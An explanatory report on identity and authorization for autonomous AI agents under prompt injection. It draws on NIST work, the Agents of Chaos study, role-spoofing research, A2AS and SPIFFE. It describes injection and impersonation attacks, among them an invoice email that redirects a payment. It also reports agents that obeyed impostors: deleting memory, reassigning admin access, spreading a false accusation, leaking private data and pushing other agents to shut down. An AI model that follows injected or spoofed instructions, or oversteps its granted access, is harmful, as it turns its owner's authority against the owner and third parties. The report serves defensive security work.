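# Authentication and identity for autonomous software agents under prompt injection

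## Agents, credentials and prompt injection

An autonomous software agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over several steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and deploy code, sort security alerts and handle routine office work. These tasks require access to systems such as mailboxes, code repositories and payment systems. Like other programs, an agent gets access by presenting credentials, which are secrets or signed statements that a service accepts as grounds for allowing a request. Unlike most programs, an agent decides what to do next by reading text, much of which strangers may have written. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in the model's context (all the text the model reads before it produces its next output), and the model follows them. If the agent holds credentials, it carries out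 those instructions under its own identity or its owner's.

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that the question of how to identify such agents came up repeatedly at IETF 127, a San Francisco meeting of the body that writes the Internet's technical standards. Much of the discussion covered old ground, according to Flanagan, because parts of that community have worked on authentication, delegation and accountability for decades.

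### One tool call from request to payment

An agent is built around a model, which takes in text and returns text. The model cannot open a network connection or move money. The software around it, called the runtime or harness, assembles the model's input, executes its tool calls and holds its connections. Tools are functions that the runtime can carry out when the model calls them, such as searching a mailbox or sending a payment, and many of them rely on another company's service. The runtime runs on a host, which is a machine, virtual machine or container with its operating system.

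The word "agent" is used in different ways. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows the agent and the "reasoning model" as separate components, with the agent repeatedly fetching tools and data for the model. "Agent" in that paper roughly means the runtime.

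Take a company that runs an accounts assistant. The assistant reads the emails that suppliers send to an invoices mailbox, compares the invoices with the company's ledger, and can pay them. It acts for the finance manager, who types one Friday that it should pay the supplier invoices falling due that week. The following then happens:

1. The manager has already signed in to the company's systems, so the runtime knows whose request this is. It assembles the context from the company's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and her message.
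2. The runtime sends the context to the model, which often runs on another company's servers. The model returns a short structured text naming a tool and its arguments, in this case a request to list the unread invoice emails.
3. The runtime parses that text, finds the matching tool, attaches the credential for the mailbox and sends the request to the mail server.
4. The mail server checks the credential and returns the emails. The runtime adds their text to the context and calls the model again.
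5. The model asks for payment of an invoice, giving an amount and an account number. The runtime attaches the credential for the payments service and passes the request on.
6. The payments service checks the credential, checks whether its holder may make such a payment, and moves the money. The confirmation goes into the context, and the loop continues until the model produces an answer for the manager instead of another tool call.

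The model does not need to see either credential, because the runtime can attach both after the model has finished its output. But *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST post on identity practices for agents, notes that keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs. An agent with permission to read those files can bring the secrets into its context.

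The account number in step 5 may have come from the ledger or from an email that an outsider wrote.

### Names, permissions and proofs

A principal is a person, service or agent to which a system attributes actions and permissions. Identification gives each principal a unique name, so the accounts assistant and the finance manager have separate entries in the company's directory. Authentication checks that a principal is who or what it claims to be. Authorization determines whether an authenticated principal may take a particular action. For example, the assistant might be allowed to pay invoices up to a certain amount but not to create new users.

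In delegation, a principal grants limited authority to another party, and the record identifies both. If a manager delegates the payment of an invoice to an accounts assistant, the payment log shows that the assistant paid it on her behalf. If she gives the assistant her password instead, the log shows that she paid it herself. NIST reports that people now commonly share both personal and work credentials with agents. Running an agent on a laptop under the user's own account has much the same effect. The company loses non-repudiation, the ability to show afterwards who did something in a way that person cannot credibly deny. NIST advises giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and binding these to the user or system that operates it. Real arrangements soon become more complicated. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South) includes use cases with agents that act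 for several users and networks in which agents delegate to other agents.

A static API key is a fixed secret string that a program sends with each request. Anyone who copies it can call the service, and the same is true of a bearer token. NIST points out that neither one proves identity.

Proof of possession adds a check that whoever presents a token also holds a matching secret key. In one common design, the issuer records a public key in the token. For each request, the program holding the token signs a short, fresh statement about that request with the corresponding private key, and the service verifies the signature against the recorded key. A thief who finds the token in a log file still lacks the private key needed to use it. NIST names one such scheme, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), as a mitigation for many kinds of token theft. DPoP extends OAuth, the widely used standard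 for giving one program limited access to another on someone's behalf.

A valid signature shows only that the request came from software able to use the private key, not why the software made it. If the accounts assistant requests a payment because of an instruction in an email, the runtime signs the statement as it would for any other payment.

Every such proof depends on a component that the verifier has to trust, called the identity anchor. If the anchor fails, the proof establishes nothing. For a private key in an ordinary file, the anchor includes everything that can read the file, usually the runtime and the host's operating system. Workload identity gives a running program a cryptographic identity based on checked facts about it, so it relies on the infrastructure that does the checking. Attestation provides signed evidence about which software is running in which configuration, and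 it can rely on hardware.

### Why the model takes orders from an email

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the model, while in indirect prompt injection the instructions arrive in a document, web page or tool result that the agent reads as it works. Indirect injection is the greater concern for an agent like the accounts assistant, because anyone who can email the invoices mailbox can add text to the model's input without an account with the company or access to its network.

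The weakness comes from how language models take input. The runtime joins the company's instructions, the manager's message and the supplier's email into one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and the model computes its output from the whole sequence. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. But this weighting is only a learned tendency, so the words of an email can still affect the output as an instruction would.

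Early web applications had a similar problem with databases. They pasted whatever a visitor typed into the text of a database command, so a visitor who typed a fragment of a command could get the database to run it. Programmers dealt with this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Ordinary language models do not separate instructions from input in this way, and it is hard to see how a useful assistant could avoid mixing them altogether. The email is supposed to influence what the accounts assistant does, because it contains the amount, the due date and perhaps a note that the supplier has already credited part of the sum. A sentence announcing new bank details looks much like the rest of the email, and it may be true, since suppliers do sometimes change banks.

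Because of this weakness, developers use guardrails, which are software safeguards meant to stop a model from accepting or acting on harmful instructions. NIST judges that guardrails confined to the model are not yet fully equipped to handle the security problems that agents create.

Suppose a supplier email contains an ordinary invoice and an injected instruction to pay a new account. The model may ignore the instruction or point it out to the manager. It may also send the runtime a request to pay the new account, and the runtime will then attach a valid credential to that request.

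### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, even though the user did not, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

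The operating system correctly identified the compiler and looked up its permissions, and no one stole a password or forged an identity. The failure occurred because the compiler acted on two sources of authority at once, its own and the user's, and the operating system checked only whether the compiler had permission, not on whose behalf it was acting.

The accounts assistant is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, because it has permission to pay and the sender of the email does not. But the compiler took outside direction only through the file name, where a programmer could add a check. The accounts assistant takes direction from any sentence it reads, so it is harder to specify in advance what it should be able to do. Booth and colleagues pose the open question of how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment.

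### Three failures with different remedies

In the accounts assistant's case, the phrase "the attacker used the agent's identity" can describe three quite different events.

**The attacker steals a credential.** The token for the payments service is in a configuration file, and the injected text gets the assistant to include the file's contents in a reply to the supplier. Or an intruder finds the token in a log, without using the model. The attacker can then call the payments service from another machine, without the assistant, for as long as the token stays valid. Proof of possession helps if the private key did not leak as well. Tokens that expire within minutes and tokens that only one service will accept also help.

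**The agent uses a valid credential for the attacker's purpose.** The assistant reads the injected text and pays the new account itself. This is known as the confused deputy problem. The token is genuine and has never left the runtime, and any proof-of-possession check succeeds. To the payments service, this is an ordinary invoice payment by an assistant authorized to make one. Stronger authentication would not prevent it, because the service has already identified the caller correctly. A rule about the particular payment might prevent it, such as one that refuses any account missing from the approved supplier list. The rule would need to run where the model's output cannot change it, such as in a policy gateway, a service outside the agent that allows or refuses each tool call before it runs.

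The company could also have the manager approve every payment. That would catch some bad ones, but NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests get used to clicking "allow" and their approvals stop providing accountability. A manager with forty invoices to approve may well not compare account numbers.

**The attacker poses as the owner to the agent.** Here the email purports to come from the finance manager and confirms that she has agreed the new bank details with the supplier. The assistant now needs to verify her identity. The credentials that authenticate the assistant to the payments service don't help, because they prove only the assistant's identity. A separate, authenticated channel for the owner's instructions does help, because the runtime can then treat a message as hers only when it comes from her signed-in session. An attacker who has taken over that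 session can defeat this protection without injecting any text. Even when the runtime correctly identifies the email as not coming from the manager, the email's text still enters the model's context, and the model may act on the false claim.

A single email can cause more than one of these failures. A false claim to be the manager may persuade the model to make the payment, so that the third failure leads to the second. They are still worth separating, because a company that has dealt thoroughly with stolen tokens may have done nothing about the other two.

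### The questions NIST put to industry

In a concept paper for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), Booth and colleagues propose a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The center, which builds example security systems from commercially available products and publishes guides to them, released the paper on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. The candidate standards include OAuth, the workload identity framework SPIFFE, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface through which agents reach outside tools and data. The project's first phase would cover only agents inside enterprises, where an organization can see and control both the agent and the systems it uses, and would leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. The accounts assistant falls within the first phase, even though its incoming email comes from outside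 the enterprise.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November conference talk. The center has published a summary of the comments on an online resource hub and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper uses "AI".) The center has not yet published a draft project description or demonstrated a design.

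*Back to the Future* reflects some of that opinion, as NIST drew its topics from the comments and other talks with industry. The post reports that enterprises and identity vendors agree that agents should have their own identities. There is less agreement about where agents should run, which NIST says greatly affects how they can be identified and authorized. Many people expect cloud deployments to offer better protection, including keys rooted in hardware, but NIST expects agents on local machines to persist. NIST (2026) then finalized general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which are relevant mainly to credential theft. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

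A separate request for information, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, asked about agent security more broadly. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that commenters widely agreed that agents present novel threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy and Cloudflare among the respondents who wanted agents to have verifiable identities, narrowly scoped permissions and very fast revocation. Several of these companies sell identity or security services, so their support is not surprising. Agreement that agents need identities also does not settle what those identities should depend on.

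The concept paper has questions on this under two separate headings, identification and prompt injection. The identification questions include whether agent identities should be "tied to specific hardware, software, or organizational boundaries", and how anyone would enforce the tie. The prompt injection questions cover which controls help prevent direct and indirect injection, and which can limit the damage once an injection has succeeded. The company using the accounts assistant needs answers to both sets. It could tie the assistant's identity to a key inside one server's security chip, to a particular version of the assistant's software, or to an entry in the company's own directory. Any of these would make it harder for another program to impersonate the assistant. But the real assistant could still read the supplier's email and pay the wrong account under its correct name, unless another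 control stopped the payment.

"Software" is also a broad term that covers both the model and the runtime. An outsider's email enters the model's context and can change what the model outputs, but it doesn't change the runtime's code or keys unless the attacker also exploits a flaw in the runtime or gets the agent to alter the runtime with its own tools.

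## Identity that depends on the model

The model is the part of an agent that an outsider's email can influence directly, which makes it an awkward basis for identity. Some designs still use it, in four ways. A developer can write a name, password or key into the model's context. The agent can rely on the model to judge who is speaking. A verifier can identify the model by its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. A verifier can also try to recognize an agent by its behavior.

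### Six agents in a live laboratory

Much of the evidence from live agents comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to messaging, memory and tools. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and an unrestricted command line, in some cases with administrator rights. Each also had an owner, the person who set it up and kept administrative control. Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, and the other two (Doug and Mira) used Claude Opus 4.6.

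The paper has eleven main case studies and five more in which the attempted attack failed. The researchers looked for single counterexamples, so the cases show that a failure can happen but not how often. The researchers also gave the agents more freedom than a careful company would.

### A name or secret in the context

OpenClaw keeps an agent's name, personality, operating instructions and notes about its owner in text files, all of which the agent can edit. The runtime inserts these files into the context on every turn, so at this level the agent's identity and whom it serves are text like any other the model reads. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and research, concludes that most identity-related vulnerabilities arise at this level, because an attacker can manipulate the instructions or misuse the tools without changing the underlying model.

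A developer might add a password that the agent presents to other services, or a passphrase that the owner uses to prove her identity to the agent. The model then has to decide whether each answer it gives would reveal the secret. In one of the case studies, the researchers planted a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details in the mailbox that Jarvis managed. Jarvis refused a stranger's direct request for the Social Security number, but supplied the whole email unredacted when the stranger asked for that instead. The same person also got Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the requester, and then the text of nine.

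These were private data, not login secrets, and the agents refused one request to hand over their configuration files. But a password in the context is protected only by the same judgement that recognized the number as sensitive under one phrasing of the request and missed it under another.

An attacker can also change the text that defines the agent. Ash came to treat a shared document as a source of standing rules, though a non-owner could still edit it. After the non-owner edited it, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the Discord server. It also passed the document to another agent without being asked. Ash kept the same name, accounts and owner throughout.

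The runtime can protect the secret fairly easily by keeping it out of the context, but the agent's instructions have to stay in the context because the model needs to read them.

### Who the model takes to be speaking

Developers train models to rank instructions by source, a ranking researchers call the instruction hierarchy. The developer's instructions take priority over the user's, and the user's take priority over anything in a tool result. This protects the accounts assistant only if the model can tell the finance manager's message from a supplier's email.

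Markers separate the parts of the model's context, and each opening marker comes with a role label, such as user or tool. A supplier cannot put a genuine marker into an email, because the software that prepares the model's input turns any typed copy into ordinary text. A model could therefore find the true role of any passage by looking back to the last genuine marker. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) notes that a network with only two layers could do this.

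Models seem to rely on clues other than role labels to identify the role of a text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built a probe that measures which role a model internally assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role labels and trained the probe, a simple classifier, to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same each time, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four open-weight models, despite the new label, the probe gave these messages an average probability of 76 to 88 percent of being user text, and never more than 20 percent of being tool output.

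Simply stating who was speaking had a similar effect. Ye and colleagues put the same command, to send out a private file, into web pages under 212 different framings. They scored each framing by how strongly the model represented the command as user text. Framings that attributed the command to the user were 24 percent of the total but made up the entire top 5 percent of scores. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2 percent of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 70 percent of the time in the highest. The probes covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may represent roles differently.

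Outsiders cannot inspect the internals of commercial models, so Edelman and colleagues measured their behaviour. They compared how often a model carried out a harmful task when the user really asked for it and when text in a tool result impersonated the user. Two models complied with forged requests about as often as with genuine ones: Claude Opus 5 (29.7 percent of forged requests and 28.6 percent of genuine ones) and GPT-5.4 (47.8 and 49.8 percent). Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 complied with forged requests about two-thirds as often as with genuine ones. The test favoured the attacker by allowing any characters to be inserted, while some real tools would filter them.

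Edelman and colleagues attribute the failure to how models learn. In ordinary training conversations, the style of a user message matches its markers, so a model can identify nearly every role by style, and training does little to teach it to use the markers instead. Further training may fix one form of this weakness and leave another. They trained one version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content and another to resist misleading formatting. Each version resisted new examples of the kind it had trained on, but training on formatting gave no protection against misleading content, and training on content helped only slightly with formatting.

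Claims of rank are a related problem. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) reports that models often ignore the priority of system instructions over the user's but strongly obey social cues such as authority or consensus. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) offers a partial counterexample. Describing a model's partner in terms of credentials and expertise shifted the balance between them by only 6 percent, which could easily be chance (p = .23). Telling the model that it was the junior trainee and should give the senior expert's judgement significant weight had more effect. The paper attributes this difference to the model treating a credential as information and the second wording as an instruction. That distinction does little to protect the accounts assistant, because an email can contain an instruction as easily as a job title.

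The runtime has a record of each message's true source, so it can check whether the model attributes the message correctly. Edelman and colleagues trained a probe to flag any part of a tool result that the model internally treats as coming from the user, and it separated clean conversations from forged ones almost perfectly. They had first tried asking the model who wrote each passage. That worked until the forged text included instructions on how to answer, after which the check caught almost none of the forgeries in one model and a quarter in the other. The probe requires access to the model's internals and detects only impersonation of the user. It would not flag an email that falsely announces new bank details in the supplier's name.

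### Impostors

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had to decide whom to obey in ordinary chats and emails. In the clearest spoofing case, a non-owner copied the display name of Chris, who owned an agent called Ash. In the channel where the non-owner and Ash had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account still had the non-owner's permanent Discord user ID and refused to cooperate. The non-owner then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the display name and tone as sufficient proof of identity. Ash went along with a system shutdown, deleted the files that held its memory and character, took a new name and reassigned administrative access.

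Several researchers had tried to pose as the owner and failed before this attempt succeeded. The difference between the two channels suggests why. Ash resisted the impostor when it checked an identifier that Discord issued and the impostor could not change, and it failed when the model judged the sender by name and tone. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions. That should help on Discord, but the model would still have to compare IDs every time, and an agent that also takes messages by email or on other platforms may have no equivalent ID there.

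In a test run after the two weeks had ended, a researcher posing as Chris told Ash that a named person was planning violence and asked it to spread the warning. Ash emailed its whole contact list and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The post failed only because Ash's account there had been suspended for an unrelated reason. The researcher had invented the emergency, but the warning came from Ash's real email account, so recipients had no technical reason to doubt its origin.

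Doug and Mira did better against a different impostor. A researcher emailed both agents from his own address, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and warning that someone had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly recognized this as social engineering and refused. When the researcher offered other kinds of proof, Doug replied, "If I accept those, I'm letting you define what counts as proof." But the agents then confirmed their decision by messaging Andy's Discord account, and each took the other's agreement as further support, although both relied on that account. If the warning had been true, an intruder would have answered their messages and the agents would have reached the same decision.

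Some models will make up a test to check a stranger's identity. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user was one of their developers, and none accepted the claim at first. The researchers then asked each model to write its own questions to check the claim. Claude refused, on the grounds that it had nothing to check the answers against. ChatGPT wrote questions but concluded that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 set a technical quiz, marked the answers and declared the user "Verified". Llama 3.2 also accepted the claim. The answers came from public documentation and general engineering knowledge.

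Qwen and Mistral answered that the new status gave no additional access or permissions. The only evidence for this is the models' chat responses, as the researchers did not observe any tool use. Abbas and Xu see the danger in how a developer might use such a verdict in their software. If the runtime saves "developer, verified" to the agent's memory, a later step may treat it as an established fact. They recommend that any stored role also record who issued it, its level of assurance and when it expires, in fields that the model's text cannot alter.

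### The authenticated prompts of A2AS

One response is to mark the text before the model reads it. Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *A2AS*, propose a security layer for agents in which the runtime attaches a verifiable label to every outside message. The authors come from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and JPMorganChase. They call the labelled messages authenticated prompts and compare them with the signed requests that programs send to online services. For the accounts assistant, the full set of A2AS controls would work roughly as follows:

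1. Software wraps the supplier's email in tags that mark it as a tool result, and wraps the manager's message in tags that mark it as user input.
2. Software computes a hash, a short value that changes if its inputs change, from details such as the message's origin, content and metadata. It writes the hash into the tags.
3. Software checks the hash before the model processes the message. It can record a message that passes, and reject one that fails.
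4. Software adds standing rules to the context. These describe the tags, tell the model to treat everything inside them as untrusted, and tell it not to follow instructions from tools by default. The company can add its own rules, for example that a person must confirm any new bank account.
5. The model reads the rules, the tags and the email together and produces its output.
6. If the output is a tool call, software can compare it with a "behavior certificate", a list of the tools, files and commands that the agent may use, and block anything outside the list.

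Software therefore verifies that the message is intact and that the tool call is on the list. Everything in between depends on the model, which has to detect the tags, give the rules more weight than the email, and apply the rules correctly to a sentence about new bank details.

The hash does not help with that sentence. A malicious email that arrives intact from the mail server passes because its origin is correct and its content is unaltered. "Authenticated" here covers the text and its route into the context, but not the sender's identity or honesty. Linking prompts to a company's identity records appears in the paper only as a possible extension.

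Neelou and colleagues describe almost the same attack, in which a hidden instruction in an invoice replaces the supplier's account number with the attacker's. In their account, the authenticated prompts provide a history for audits and investigations, while the certificate blocks the attack by making the agent read-only, so it cannot schedule payments. That restriction would stop the theft, but it would also prevent the accounts assistant from doing its job, which is to make payments.

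Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may interpret the rules differently or follow them only in part, which they call "security reasoning drift", but argue that the controls back one another up. The certificate is an independent check, but the tags, the defensive rules and the company's policies are all text for the same model, so an email that misleads the model can defeat all three together. Ye and colleagues' results give some reason to worry about this, because the models they probed relied more on the style of text than on the built-in role labels. They did not test the A2AS tags, and explicit rules about the tags may well help. Neelou and colleagues state that the defensive rules significantly reduce successful attacks, but leave benchmarks of context protection to further research.

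### One set of weights, many agents

A verifier can also check which model is running. Anyone with the weights can compute a hash of them, and changing even one weight changes the hash. A company that uses a model over the Internet does not have the weights, so it has to rely on the provider's word or on a fingerprint, a pattern in the model's outputs or internal activity that distinguishes it from other models. Otsuka and colleagues describe SVIP, a method that turns a model's internal states into a signal an outsider can check, as evidence that a particular model produced a particular output. They also describe a proposal to put a hash of the model and its software version into the agent's identity document, so that any modification cancels the identity.

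These methods can reveal that a provider has quietly substituted a cheaper model or that an intruder has tampered with the weights. Model cards, in which developers describe a model's training and intended use, don't prove that the deployed model is the one described.

However, identifying a model does not identify the agent that uses it. If the company's accounts assistant and its customer-service agent use the same model, they have the same weights and the same hash, and thousands of agents at other companies may share them. In *Agents of Chaos*, a perfect fingerprint would only have sorted the six agents into two groups. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an operator can also copy one agent many times and have every copy present the same credential, for example to gain extra votes in a system where agents vote. Telling the copies apart requires something outside the weights, such as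 a key tied to particular hardware.

Even a fingerprint unique to one agent would not protect against prompt injection, because the supplier's email changes the model's input for a few minutes without altering its weights. Otsuka and colleagues describe such a hijacking, in which the token still has a valid signature and the model hash still matches while the agent carries out someone else's instructions.

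### Behaviour as a signature

Otsuka and colleagues write that "behavior cannot be used as an identity signal," even though injection shows up in what an agent does. Their reason is that agents are nondeterministic, meaning that the same prompt can lead to materially different actions. Most models generate each word partly at random, the context changes from one task to the next, and a developer may alter the instructions or tools after the agent enrols. An agent's behaviour therefore lacks the stability that lets a fingerprint identify a person.

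A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, in parallel to move a file. They had the same model and the same owner, but Doug refused and Mira complied. Anyone trying to infer the agents' models or owners from these responses would probably have guessed that they differed. Agents can also make mistakes about identity. In another case, an agent read its own earlier messages in a shared channel, mistook them for the work of a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code so that the two could compare.

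Still, randomness alone does not prove as much as the survey's sentence suggests. People's handwriting and spending also vary, yet banks still find unusual spending informative. Over hundreds of actions, an agent may have habits regular enough to make a sudden change worth investigating. Otsuka and colleagues accept something like this when they call for anomaly detection as part of checking credentials. But behaviour cannot establish which agent is making a single request. It is also weak evidence of injection when the attacker wants something ordinary. The accounts assistant pays invoices every Friday, so one more payment of a normal size would fit the pattern.

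The Box Commons, a trade association in formation, takes the opposite position in *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), its public comment on NIST's concept paper. It argues that an agent's identity is incomplete without its "verified behavioral safety posture". An independent auditor would test the agent and issue a signed credential with an expiry date. The credential would cover a particular combination of model version, instructions, tools and safety controls, and a change to any of these could require a new assessment. The agent would present this credential alongside its ordinary one to enter a sensitive system. The Box Commons compares the two credentials to a driver's licence and insurance.

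The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Otsuka and colleagues deny that a verifier can recognize an agent from its behaviour. The Box Commons would establish the agent's identity by conventional cryptographic means and then attach a test result. Nondeterminism complicates that plan too, because an auditor sees only a sample of what the agent might do, but a sample can support a judgement about risk even when it cannot identify the agent.

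A harder problem is ensuring that the agent holding a certificate is still the one that the auditor tested. An OpenClaw agent can rewrite its own instructions during a conversation, so under the Box Commons' rule it might need a new assessment several times a day. A payments service also can't learn anything from a March certificate about the email that the agent read this morning. The comment does claim that certified agents would do less damage after an injection, but it attributes this to constraints "enforced at the system level rather than the prompt level". In that case the protection comes from software outside the model, and the certificate records that someone checked that software. The Box Commons is developing such credentials, so it has an interest in their adoption.

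### What only the model can notice

The best argument for involving the model is that the other components lack the context to judge the request. When the accounts assistant requests a payment, the payments service receives an amount, an account number and a valid token. It does not receive the email, in which the sender pressed for payment within the hour, contradicted last month's letter and asked the assistant not to tell the manager about the change. The model has this information and may detect that the request is suspicious even though every credential is genuine.

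A non-owner told the agent Jarvis that a bank account number in an old email was wrong and pressed it to correct the stored record directly. Jarvis could have made the change because it shared storage with the mail server, but it repeatedly declined and insisted on handling email only through the proper interface. An access check based on Jarvis's existing permissions would have allowed the edit.

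Other agents recognized false authority immediately. One refused more than 14 variations on fake override commands and official-looking tags, observing that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". After refusing to move the file, Doug warned Mira about the researcher's pattern of starting with a legitimate conversation about research, then making small requests that exposed more and more of the system. Mira agreed to be more careful. Each request looked harmless by itself, so a rule that examined one command at a time could easily have passed them all.

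A model other than the one that runs the agent could read the same text and look for the same signs. It would have the advantage that the attacker had not been talking to it, though it would still be reading text the attacker wrote.

Nobody can predict when the model will judge identity correctly. Jarvis protected the mail records but gave away the Social Security number. Ash detected an impostor in one channel and obeyed the same impostor in another. Such a record would justify letting the model stop a payment, but not treating its agreement as proof that the manager approved one. A mistaken refusal usually delays the manager by a few minutes, though it can do more harm when an intruder really has taken over an account. Doug and Mira dismissed every alternative proof that the supposed Andy offered. Had he been the real Andy, locked out of his accounts, they would have gone on taking orders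 from the intruder.

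## Identity issued by the runtime

Infrastructure can establish an agent's identity without input from the model. The runtime is an ordinary program, so other software can check which machine and user account it runs under and issue a credential based on those facts. The check does not use the text of an email, so an attacker cannot pass it by writing a persuasive message.

### What companies give agents today

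Many companies use something simpler. NIST warns in its August 2026 post about sharing credentials, using local user accounts, and granting more access than the task requires. It also warns about static API keys and long-lived tokens, which are often the fastest way to get a prototype working.

NIST acknowledges that these problems are decades old, but agents make them worse. A developer may create an agent for one short task and give it a key that outlasts the task by months. Even without an attacker, an agent trying to finish its work may find orphaned credentials, which nobody manages any more, and use them to extend its own access. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9 percent of organizations treat agents as principals in their own right, while 45.6 percent run them on shared API keys.

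For companies that want to improve, NIST points to existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). OAuth mainly covers access that someone has granted, while SPIFFE covers the identity of the running program.

### How SPIRE identifies a running program

SPIFFE is an open standard for naming programs and giving them credentials, and SPIRE is software that implements it. As SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains, SPIRE has a central server that signs credentials and a local service on every machine that hands them out. (SPIRE calls the local service an "agent", but it has no connection with AI agents.)

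Suppose the company runs its accounts assistant on a virtual machine rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). An administrator first registers the assistant with the SPIRE server. The entry contains a SPIFFE ID, which combines the company's domain with a path such as /finance/accounts-assistant. It also lists the facts that a program must match to receive that ID, which SPIRE calls selectors. The administrator might require a certain user ID and a certain program file. The assistant then gets and uses its identity as follows:

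1. The machine starts up, and the local service obtains a document from AWS that identifies the machine. It sends the document to the SPIRE server.
2. The server asks AWS whether the document is valid. If it is, the server gives the local service a credential of its own. It may also record further facts about the machine, such as the tags that the company has put on it.
3. The server sends over the registration entries for programs that may run on that machine. The local service creates the keys, the server signs a certificate for each program, and the local service stores the certificates until the programs ask for them.
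4. The assistant's runtime starts and asks the local service for its identity. It presents no password or key.
5. The local service gets the caller's process ID from the kernel, the core of the operating system. It uses the process ID to look up facts such as the user ID, group ID and file path. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, it can also look up the service account and namespace, and it can check which container image the program came from.
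6. The local service compares these facts with the registration entries. If they match, it hands over a short-lived certificate and the private key that goes with it. The certificate contains the SPIFFE ID and the public key.
7. The runtime connects to the payments service using mutual TLS, a form of encrypted connection in which each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The payments service checks the signature and expiry date, reads the SPIFFE ID, and decides whether that ID may make the payment.

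A program that needs a password to fetch its other passwords has to keep the first one somewhere, usually in a file. SPIRE avoids this old problem in step 4. The runtime needs no initial secret because AWS identifies the machine and the kernel identifies the process.

SPIFFE calls the certificate an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document). The server can also issue an SVID as a signed token, for services that cannot use certificates.

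### What the certificate proves

The payments service receives none of the underlying evidence, so it relies on the SPIRE server's signature as assurance that AWS recognized the machine and that a process there matched the registered facts when it collected the credential. The connection also proves that the caller holds the private key. The identity anchor is therefore the SPIRE server, AWS, and the machine's kernel and local service. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* similarly describes the checks as covering the infrastructure and how the program came to be running on it.

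The certificate doesn't identify the agent's task or who wrote the text that led to a request. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". If a supplier's email causes the model to pay a new account, the assistant still runs on the same machine under the same user ID, and its certificate is still correct.

The certificate is incomplete even as a description of the software. A user ID and file path would still match if someone replaced the program at that path. Checking the exact container image is stronger, but an agent often loads its instructions and memory from files outside the image, so an OpenClaw agent that rewrote its own personality file would keep its SPIFFE ID. The model usually runs on another company's servers, and the certificate would stay the same if that company switched models.

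The selectors also need care when the agent can run shell commands. If the registration entry lists only a user ID, every program running under that ID qualifies for the certificate, including programs the agent starts. An injected instruction might then use such a program to get the credential, even though the model never sees the credential. The company can reduce this risk by registering stricter selectors and by running the agent's commands under a different user ID in a separate container.

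All of these identities rely on cryptography. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed mathematical weaknesses in some algorithms now in use, without naming the algorithms. They wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

### Where the agent runs

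SPIRE's first two steps show why NIST emphasizes where an agent runs, because they depend on a platform that can identify the machine. AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud can identify the virtual machines they rent out, and a Kubernetes cluster can identify its own nodes.

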